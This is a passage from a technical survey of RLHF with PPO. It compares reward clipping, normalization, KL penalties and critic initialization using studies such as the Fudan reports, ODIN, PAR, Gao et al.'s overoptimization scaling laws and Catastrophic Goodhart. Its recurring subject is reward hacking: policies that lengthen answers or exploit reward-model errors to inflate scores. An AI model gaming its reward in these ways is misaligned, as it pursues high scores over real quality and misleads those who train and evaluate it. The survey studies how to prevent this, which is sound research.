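Constraining rewards should in theory have effects similar to constraining advantages, so the team recommends constraining the rewards. It also recommends combining a loose clip with another limit on the policy, in practice the KL penalty. Finding the best tight clip would take many training runs, each with human evaluation, because the reward curve doesn't show which one that is. A loose clip doesn't need to be set as precisely, since it removes only the most extreme scores and leaves the KL penalty to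 limit slower drift.

Adjusting the reward has another benefit that the team doesn't mention. The critic's targets and the policy's advantages both come from the reward, so changing it keeps the two consistent. Clipping advantages affects only the policy, so the critic still learns from the extreme scores.

Historical statistics are also steadier than those of a minibatch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mean and standard deviation of the advantages can be noisy when a minibatch is small. The size of a response's update then depends partly on which other responses are in its minibatch. Computing the statistics over the whole sampling batch before splitting it can reduce this noise.

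The advice against mixing is less firm than it sounds, because PPO-max itself combines normalized and clipped rewards with value clipping. That is not one of the two combinations that converged in the appendix, though PPO-max also adds a KL penalty.

### Comparing settings at equal length

The Fudan curves can't show which clipping threshold gives the best chat model, and a simple win rate is also misleading, since judges tend to favour long answers. *ODIN* (2024), a study by researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, dealt with this by comparing models whose responses have about the same average length. It measures quality by a win score against the SFT model,

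$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\mathrm{win}} - n_{\mathrm{lose}}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test prompts. A model with 120 wins, 90 losses and 90 ties on 300 prompts would get 60, and 50 means parity.

The study plots each trained model by response length and win score. The upper edge of each method's points, called the Pareto front, shows the best score the method achieved at each length. A real improvement raises the front, while a setting that only makes answers longer moves a model to the right along it.

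The policy was Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. The team trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. PPO used 7,494 prompts, with 702 updates per run. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 300 test prompts, with each pair shown in both orders because GPT-4 tends to favour one position. The search covered three learning rates, three reward-clipping settings, three ratio-clipping thresholds, four KL weights and three sampling-batch sizes. That is 324 combinations, although the team didn't finish all the runs with the smallest KL weight.

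| Setting | Values | Effect on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clip | ±2, ±4, none | Some thresholds raised it near the SFT model's length |
| PPO ratio clip ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, smaller values gained about 2.5 points |
| KL weight | 0.0025 to 0.02 | Little effect near the SFT model's length when reward clipping was included |
| Sampling batch | 32, 64, 256 | Larger batches gave no benefit |

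This study clips the raw reward score at fixed bounds without normalizing it first. Clipping at a suitable threshold helped, including with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the critic with the score of the policy's most likely response. But a clip at ±1 was too strict for ReMax and kept the policy from learning from better responses. *ODIN* cites the first Fudan report and likewise concludes that reward clipping needs careful tuning. Because of this difficulty, the Fudan team had also concluded that it was better to keep the clip loose and rely on something else.

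The settings also interacted. When the search included reward clipping, ratio clips of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2, so the trend in the table no longer held. Larger KL weights limited length but also kept the policy close to the SFT model and lowered its win score.

Every update used 32 responses, so with a sampling batch of 256, seven out of eight updates learned from responses that an older version of the policy had written. More reuse made long responses more likely, and the win score near the SFT model's length was lower than with fresh responses only. The researchers had expected reuse to reduce reward hacking, because an older policy should have hacked less. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly found that performance on mathematics problems fell when a batch was split into more than two minibatches. In the Fudan ablations, three out of four updates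 used older responses.

Overall, the researchers could not find simple rules for tuning PPO against length hacking, so they changed the reward model. Theirs has two output layers on a shared network. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and their sum has to rank the human comparisons correctly. For a response with $L$ tokens, training also minimizes

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

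where $\rho$ is the correlation across a minibatch. The first term removes length from the quality score and the second gathers it in the length score. A further term pushes the two output layers towards orthogonal weights. PPO then uses $r^Q$ alone.

This cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the resulting front was above ordinary PPO's, even though the baseline's tuning also covered reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred the models trained this way. So in this setup, fixing a known flaw in the reward model helped more than adjusting how PPO uses its scores.

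### Bounds that move and bounds that stay

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the historical operations more directly. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on chat preferences for one epoch. One run normalized rewards by their running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Another clipped them to the range from $\mu - s$ to $\mu + s$. Because

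$$\mathrm{clip}(r,\,\mu-s,\,\mu+s) = \mu + s\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\mu}{s},\,-1,\,1\Big),$$

this is the Fudan clip with δ = 1, converted back to the original units. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that the policy's response would win against the reference response, according to the reward model.

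| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against SFT, corrected for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Normalized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one running deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations. Normalization and clipping with running statistics did not prevent the collapse. The policies trained this way wrote responses more than three times as long as the SFT model's.

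In the same study, a fixed ceiling on the raw reward reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more. This fits the idea that a clip centred on a running mean gives little protection because its limits rise with the policy's scores. PAR's upper limit is fixed at 1, and PAR also cancels each prompt's offset by comparing responses to the same prompt. The idea explains the good result for rescaling by the running minimum and maximum less well, since those can move too. But that rescaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however high the raw scores go, which may give the KL penalty more relative weight.

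Fu and colleagues have a different but compatible explanation. Very large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic predicts them badly, and its errors reach the policy through the advantages. The loss curves support this, as the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

Their experiments also temper the result from *ODIN*. PPO with an ODIN reward model also collapsed in this setup, with a length-corrected win rate of zero and responses four times as long as the SFT model's. Removing the correlation between length and score in human comparisons evidently doesn't guarantee that it stays absent once the policy writes very different responses.

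### When advantage normalization matters

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, made the strongest case for normalizing advantages. They asked why PPO often lost in academic comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They suspected poor PPO settings and added three changes to a plain version of PPO, one after another.

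The first change was advantage normalization. The next was a larger batch. The plain version used 64 responses, while their usual setting was 512, split into four minibatches. Finally, they let the reference model follow the policy slowly through an exponential moving average, which mixes a little of the policy's weights into the reference model's after each update. They reasoned that a fixed reference model might hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

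They tested this on dialogue with HH-RLHF, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They also tested it on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, using CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogues. For the programming problems, the table shows the share that the model solved within a certain number of attempts.

| | SFT model | Plain PPO | + advantage normalization | + large batch | + moving reference model |
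|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS easy, 5 tries | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS medium, 5 tries | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| APPS hard, 5 tries | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, 10 tries | 0.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| CodeContest, 100 tries | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| CodeContest, 1,000 tries | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 21.4% |

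On dialogue, plain PPO achieved nearly all of the gain, and the three changes together added only 0.012. On APPS, plain PPO made the model much worse than the SFT model, and advantage normalization recovered most of the loss. The changes therefore mattered least in chat training, which is what the Fudan team studied.

In every row of Xu and colleagues' table, adding advantage normalization improves results at least as much as enlarging the batch, although they write that the large batch brought the most significant benefit. This may be partly because normalization was added first, when the failing method had the most room to improve. Each column includes all the changes to its left, so the table doesn't show which change is better by itself. In a separate test on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, larger batches improved results at all three levels of difficulty.

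The scale of the rewards may explain why normalization mattered so much on the programming tasks. On APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all tests and 0 otherwise. If success is rare and the critic predicts a return near 0, the tokens of a correct program have advantages close to 10, while those of all other programs have advantages near 0. The policy's learning rate was also 20 times that of the Fudan ablations. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across minibatches. Reward clipping had no effect here because the threshold was 20 and the maximum reward was 10.

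These runs also weaken the Fudan warning against mixing modifications. The implementation used value-loss clipping throughout, and the final version added advantage and value normalization. A model trained with that version scored 22.4% on the CodeContest test set with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of DPO in 42 of 100 cases and DPO's in 30. Larger minibatches and a KL penalty may have prevented the conflict that the Fudan team saw, but neither study tested this by varying them.

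The advice to use large batches should also account for the learning rate. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that doubling the number of prompts per batch slowed progress if the learning rate stayed the same. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size kept the learning curve close to the original, because averaging over more prompts reduces noise in the gradient and so allows larger steps. Above about 2,000 prompts per batch, the noise fell more slowly and the rule stopped working well.

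### Group and batch statistics in reasoning tasks

Most recent work on normalization concerns models learning to solve mathematics problems. The policy usually writes several answers to each prompt, as in GRPO, so normalization can use statistics from the answers to one prompt or from the whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) compared these options in one code base, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each.

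For an answer with reward $r$, the two standard versions are

$$A^{\mathrm{group}} = \frac{r-\mu_{\mathrm{group}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{group}}}, \qquad A^{\mathrm{batch}} = \frac{r-\mu_{\mathrm{batch}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause trouble because it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. If seven are correct, the standard deviation drops to 0.33 and the one wrong answer gets −2.65.

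Liu and colleagues saw the effect in training. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, and removing the standard deviation made training more stable and more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards remained varied and removing it made little difference. The best version overall took the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the batch,

$$A = \frac{r-\mu_{\mathrm{group}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}}.$$

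This normalization still compares each answer with others to the same prompt, but nearly uniform rewards for one prompt no longer inflate that prompt's advantages. Lite PPO combines it with a loss that weights every token equally. On models without earlier instruction training, Lite PPO did better on six mathematics benchmarks than GRPO and its more elaborate successor, DAPO.

*Secrets of RLHF* reports that normalization over the batch gave more stable gains when rewards had a larger scale. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas, because multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the advantage stays the same. The difference must come from something outside the formulas or from chance variation between runs.

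Other teams found that the choice matters little. *Magistral* compared minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization, and found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of response length. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also found that group, batch and no normalization gave similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model. In their much larger study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, normalization mainly affected how quickly a model approached its best performance and hardly changed how good that performance was. Some developers now don't divide by the standard deviation. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, only subtracts the group mean, because its rewards already lie between 0 and 1 and dividing would amplify noise when a group's results are nearly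 uniform.

These results don't contradict the large effect that Xu and colleagues found on programming tasks. The "no normalization" setting in Khatri and colleagues' comparison still subtracts the mean reward of the prompt's answers and omits only the division. Plain PPO in Xu and colleagues' older study relied on a critic for its baseline and had rewards of up to 10.

The reasoning experiments are an even weaker guide to chat training. Liu and colleagues checked answers with a fixed rule and used no critic or KL penalty. They had no learned reward model whose highest scores might be errors, so their experiments can't test whether clipping protects against reward hacking. But the group mean may be more useful in chat training than in mathematics, because it cancels prompt-specific offsets exactly. The Fudan recipe relies on the critic to remove these offsets.

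## Does PPO need a KL penalty to stay stable?

Clipping rewards slows the policy's drift from the SFT model but doesn't stop it. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty and concluded that policy constraints are the key to making PPO work. Six months later, the same group ran PPO without the penalty and found that it could stay stable if the reward model was trained on cleaner labels. Later work suggests that the penalty is one of several ways to prevent collapse, and that a strong penalty often makes the final model worse.

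### A charge on every token

The penalty compares the probability that the policy gave each token with the probability that the reference model gives it. With a penalty weight $\eta$, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r_\psi(x,y) \;-\; \eta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 everywhere else. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* give the same form of the penalty.

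The log-ratio of a single sampled token estimates the KL divergence, which is an average over the whole vocabulary. The estimate is correct on average, but a single one can be negative. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is −0.69 and the policy receives a small bonus.

The log-ratios add up over a whole response. A total of 10 gives a penalty of 0.5 at a weight of 0.05, but only 0.01 at a weight of 0.001. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 62% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5, but barely more than half the time if they differ by 0.01.

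This difference in weight can determine whether a bad habit raises the policy's total reward. Suppose a stock phrase of ten tokens adds 1 point to the reward-model score, and the SFT model gives each token a probability of 0.1. A policy that is certain to write the phrase has a total log-ratio of about 23 on those tokens. A weight of 0.05 gives a penalty of 1.15, which is more than the point gained, while a weight of 0.001 gives a penalty of only 0.02. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores were twice as large, the same weight would restrain the policy half as much, so weights from different studies are only roughly comparable.

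Zheng and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It should keep the policy from settling too early on one kind of response, and it should keep responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Both appear when the divergence is split into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the policy's outputs are. The other term is high when the policy generates text to which the SFT model assigns high probability.

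The penalty does little to protect variety, though, because it is computed only on what the policy writes. If the SFT model opens its responses in two equally likely ways and the policy drops one of them, the KL divergence is just 0.69, which lowers the reward by 0.03 at a penalty weight of 0.05.

### The first report's evidence

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 visibly corrected the training curves late in the run, while policies trained with only clipped rewards kept drifting. All the constraints the team tried could make training converge, but only penalties on KL divergence or entropy kept it stable for long.

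The team also found that RLHF could improve responses significantly while the KL divergence from the SFT model stayed almost at zero. This may be less surprising if the curve shows an average per token, because small values can add up to a considerable total over a whole response. For example, 0.02 per token adds up to 6 over 300 tokens.

In an appendix, the team compared several penalty weights and found that the weaker the penalty, the higher the reward and the further the policy moved from the SFT model. The team doesn't report human ratings for each weight, so the comparison shows how much the penalty restrains the policy but not which weight produces the best chat model. In the *ODIN* experiments, larger weights shortened responses but also lowered the win score. The Fudan team lists as a limitation that it aimed more for stability than for final performance.

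The runs fluctuated at the start whatever the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty can't do much about this because it starts at zero, since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

### How real was the disagreement with Anthropic?

Anthropic had used a much smaller weight of 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced HH-RLHF. It thought the penalty probably had very little impact during most of training and might be unnecessary, because the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1.

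Zheng and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that the penalty is critical. The two results hardly conflict, since a penalty can be negligible at one weight and decisive at a weight 50 times larger. At the larger weight, 0.05, a divergence of 100 would subtract 5 points from the reward.

Model size may partly explain why Anthropic could train with almost no KL penalty while the Fudan team's vanilla PPO collapsed. Anthropic trained policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found the smaller ones generally harder to stabilize. It had to cut some runs short because they became unstable. Anthropic thought this was probably because nearly all its comparisons contained responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so responses from much smaller policies were unlike most of the reward model's training data.

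Anthropic's training also showed over-optimization. To test for it, the company split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The scores agreed early on, but later the second reward model gave lower ones, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Anthropic's larger runs could stay stable without a meaningful KL penalty, but their scores still became inflated.

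### Clipping, importance sampling and entropy

The Fudan team also tried three other ways to restrain the policy:

| Constraint | What it acts on | Result in the Fudan runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Change since the policy wrote the current batch | Little effect at any threshold |
| Importance sampling fixed to the reference model | Probability ratio in the PPO update | Late fluctuations; with a KL penalty, steadier training but a weaker final policy |
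| Entropy bonus | Loss of variety | Stable with the right settings, but very sensitive to them |

Ratio clipping is the standard safeguard in PPO, but it did not stabilize training as the KL penalty did. The likely reason is that clipping affects little of the loss. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues, and the clip affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. Turning off both this clip and value-loss clipping did not meaningfully change the reward, and removing the probability ratio as well improved it slightly.

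The clip also resets with every batch. A token that becomes 2% more likely with each batch never reaches a 20% limit, but after 100 batches it is about seven times as likely.

Ahmadian and colleagues kept the KL penalty in their training. They call it crucial because a policy that optimizes the reward model without it becomes less coherent, though they did not study over-optimization. Their results support dropping PPO's clipping but don't show that the penalty is unnecessary.

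PPO uses a probability ratio to correct for responses that an older policy wrote, a technique called importance sampling. Zheng and colleagues fixed the ratio's denominator to the reference model and compare this to reusing old responses without limit. They expected serious harm but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty to this setup made training steadier and also removed the early fluctuations, but the final policy was worse.

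One explanation is that the clip now applies to the total change since the SFT model. Once a good token has become 20% more likely than it was in the SFT model, the PPO objective stops rewarding further increases in its probability. This would restrain the policy from the first batch, when the KL penalty is still close to zero, but would also limit how much the policy can learn. The report is not entirely clear about the setup, however. An appendix caption describes it as aligning the responses with the current policy, which sounds like the opposite.

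An entropy bonus directly rewards the policy for being uncertain about the next token. It needs no reference model, but without one it doesn't distinguish useful variety from nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, entropy peaks at 10.8 nats, when the policy gives every token equal probability.

The Fudan team therefore capped the bonus, and changing the cap by only 10% made training fail. With the right cap, the bonus stabilized training but had no clear advantage over the KL penalty. The KL penalty was easier to use, probably because the second term in the split formula above limits its preference for variety to responses that the SFT model might plausibly give.

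### Stable runs without the penalty

In the second report, Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty to see how different reward models affected PPO. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on HH-RLHF, and ran PPO for 2,000 iterations.

The team trained three of the reward models on data in which it had reversed or softened labels that looked wrong. With these, the KL divergence rose roughly linearly and perplexity remained fairly steady. The team trained two others on the original labels. One was a standard reward model, and the other used an adaptive margin that required larger score gaps for stronger preferences. With both, the KL divergence rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated widely, and perplexity became erratic.

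These runs are better evidence about the cause of instability than a comparison between the two reports, because they used the same PPO settings and differed in the reward model. The reward models also had different score ranges, which could have affected training. But Adam largely cancels a constant difference in scale, so this seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

Wang and colleagues conclude that PPO can remain highly stable without a KL penalty, and they cite Anthropic's experience in support. The evidence covers a limited stretch of training, and the KL divergence was still rising even in the steady runs. In the first report, tight reward clipping had also looked stable for a while, but the team expected a longer run to collapse. The steady curves also don't show that the resulting chat models were better, which would require comparing their responses.

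The group kept the penalty in the second report's experiments with several rounds of PPO, where the policy has more time to drift, and again used a weight of 0.05.

The PPO set-up may also have helped. In the second report, the training batch had 32 responses, and each of eight GPUs generated four responses per prompt. If these 32 responses were the whole sampling batch, PPO updated the policy once before generating new ones, compared with four times in the first report's ablations. Fresh responses were evidently not enough by themselves, since the runs with uncorrected labels still became erratic.

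### Over-optimization with perfect labels

If the KL penalty mainly compensated for wrong labels, clean labels should make it unnecessary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already studied what happens when the labels contain no contradictions.

They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and then optimized a policy against them. Since they treated the gold score as the policy's true quality, they could measure that quality at every step.

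The gold score first rose and then fell, although every label was correct. Larger reward models and more data helped. A reward model can therefore be exploitable because it is small or was trained on too few examples.

The gold score under reinforcement learning followed a simple formula. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

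Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later damage from over-optimization. Setting the derivative to zero gives the divergence at which the gold score peaks:

$$\mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}.$$

The peak is very sensitive to the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, while $\beta$ did. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, the peak is at a divergence of about 106 when $\beta = 0.3$ and about 403 when $\beta = 0.25$. A penalty that stops one policy at the right point could therefore stop another much too early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes theoretically how the permitted divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

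When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training would have. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty scored higher on the learned reward model but not measurably higher on the gold score. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

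They left out the penalty in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. Those runs were regular enough for the formula to fit them well, even while the gold score was falling. Training without a penalty can therefore be smooth while quality steadily declines, which matters for reading the second report's curves.

If the KL penalty works like early stopping, a developer could in principle get an equally good model by training without it and picking the right checkpoint. In practice, developers have no gold score, so they need human evaluation or a good detector, such as the one by Miao and colleagues, to find that checkpoint. A penalty may be more useful when a policy collapses abruptly, since such a run may leave no good late checkpoint.

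### When a small divergence hides a large error

A KL penalty can also fail in principle, depending on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and examines how much a policy can raise its average reward while its KL divergence stays small.

If rewards follow a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that moving towards them requires a large KL divergence. Raising the average reward by $m$ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least $m^2/2$, so an increase of 10 standard deviations requires at least 50.

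The result is very different for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one in 100 million responses from the SFT model gets a score above 10,000 by mistake. A policy that writes such a response once in every thousand attempts gains at least 10 points on average, even if the quality of its other responses is unchanged. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, so at a weight of 0.05 the penalty is 0.0005.

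Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, true quality need not improve at all. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as the penalty weight approaches zero.

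Real reward models probably don't meet the second set of conditions. Their errors depend on features such as length and confidence, which are also related to quality. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed also show that at least one of these conditions can fail.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case is more realistic. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores for the chat model's responses looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which makes the KL penalty a very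 good defence against exploits like this.

The theorem also doesn't mean that PPO would find the dangerous policies. PPO can reinforce only responses sampled from the policy, and tens of thousands of samples will almost certainly not include an error that occurs once in 100 million. Still, a KL penalty alone doesn't guarantee that PPO will avoid these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, so reward clipping can prevent a failure that the KL penalty can't. They also argue that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF with imperfect rewards has worked so far.

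### Reasoning models without a penalty

The KL penalty can keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it can prevent the policy from losing variety. When training on math problems, a program can usually check the answer, so there is no learned reward model and only the second purpose applies. The penalty may also limit how much the policy learns.

In several experiments, the second effect was larger. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), which trains models to choose among ways of reasoning, removing the KL penalty raised average results by 2.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a KL weight of 0.04 with GRPO. The penalty delayed a collapse, but accuracy was substantially lower because the policy stayed too close to the original model.

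In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found another way to limit drift. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems for 500 steps without a KL penalty. One version made a single update per batch before generating new answers. The other split each batch into two updates, so the second update used answers from a slightly older policy.

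The version that used only fresh answers drifted less from the original model and kept a higher entropy, even though only the other version had the help of ratio clipping and a small entropy term. The fresh-answer version also solved more problems on the first attempt, with 55.4% against 53.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 38.4% against 36.2% on the 2025 AIME. But it did worse on the 2025 test with 16 attempts per problem. Reusing responses may also have caused some of the instability that the KL penalty corrected in the Fudan ablations.

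Other experiments show that dropping the penalty can be unsafe even outside chat training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to turn questions into database queries. Without a penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving. A second run started with a penalty weight of 0.005, lowered it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removed it after 80. Entropy lasted about twice as long, learning continued past step 100, and final accuracy was about 2% better. These weights are far below the Fudan team's 0.05, though differences in reward scale make the numbers hard to compare.

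*ARMOR* (2026) studied training that continues past the point where over-optimization appears. Without a KL penalty, performance on the 2024 AIME began to fall immediately. A very strong penalty kept it stable but prevented any gains. The study traces the decline to a loss of useful ways of reasoning, indicated by a sharp rise in the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. This divergence is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model often gives. The ordinary penalty increases little when this happens, as in the example with two openings.

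A model can also learn from its own confidence instead of checked answers. This makes the reward unreliable again, and a KL penalty does not fix that. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty weight of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse in such training but did not substantially improve final accuracy.

So the penalty is useful even when the reward model is sound, because the policy can still lose variety. But a fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy back to the SFT model even after it has found something better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained with a learned reward model and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty measured drift from there. This worked better than a fixed penalty. Gradually lowering the penalty weight also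 helped, but less, probably because a weaker penalty doesn't hold the policy near the good responses it has already found. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, longer intervals between resets gave a better balance between true reward and divergence.

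## How should the policy and the critic be prepared before PPO?

The Fudan runs still fluctuated at the start, even with the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues suspected that PPO was mostly still training the critic at this point, which left the policy without a consistent direction. So they used PPO-max to test how much the starting weights of the policy and the critic matter.

Skipping supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. When PPO started from a pre-trained language model that had never seen example dialogues, training failed and the model became much worse at producing ordinary language. Its responses also earned lower rewards than those of a fine-tuned policy. The team concluded that RLHF requires a fine-tuned policy.

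The critic's starting weights mattered much less. The team normally copied them from the reward model, but also tried copying the SFT model and adding an output layer with random weights. Both versions converged to similar results and differed mainly in early numerical stability. Training the critic alone before PPO made the early steps steadier, and the team recommends this in place of the usual learning-rate warm-up.

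The team again compared training curves rather than finished chat models. The instruction to train the critic until its loss approaches zero calls for some caution, because a loss very close to zero could mean that the critic has memorized its training responses. Even an ideal critic makes errors on a half-written response, since the response can still turn out well or badly.

### Why a reward model makes an imperfect critic

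Initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model is convenient because the reward model already outputs a single number on the right scale. But the reward model's comparison loss uses only the score at the end of a response, so it doesn't determine what the output layer produces earlier in the response.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, looked at these unused scores while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. In their example, the finished summary scored 0.65, but the scores after each of the first six tokens were between about −4.5 and −7, and the score rose above zero only at the final question mark. Scores for unfinished text were almost all negative with every policy and reward model they examined.

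A critic has to predict the final score from an unfinished response. If a policy's summaries usually score near 0.65, the prediction after the first word should be near 0.65. A critic copied from the reward model might start by predicting −5.

How much harm this does depends on $\lambda$, which controls how far ahead the advantage estimate extends. To compute a token's advantage, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from before that token. An error in this prediction is harmless on average, because it changes the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount, and PPO can't make all of them more likely at once. An error in the prediction after the token is more harmful. If the policy ends the response, the advantage uses the actual score, but if it continues, the advantage relies on a prediction that is far too low.

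Suppose a policy can end its response now or end it 50 tokens later, and would get a score of 1 either way. The critic predicts −2 for all unfinished text:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of ending now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advantage of going on | 0 | 0.23 | 3 |

An accurate critic would give both choices an advantage of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the bad critic raises both advantages by 3, which adds noise but favours neither choice. With $\lambda = 0.95$, PPO strongly favours ending the response, although the longer response is just as good.

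### Training the critic first

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes responses shrinking in this way. The ByteDance team was training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to reason at length about mathematics problems. A fixed rule gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward itself did not favour short responses. With ordinary PPO, responses still became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

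The team traced the problem to a critic initialized from a reward model. Its predictions were lowest at the beginning of a response and rose towards the end, which gave early tokens positive advantages regardless of their merit. The team explained that each token adds a small positive error, and these errors accumulate along the response.

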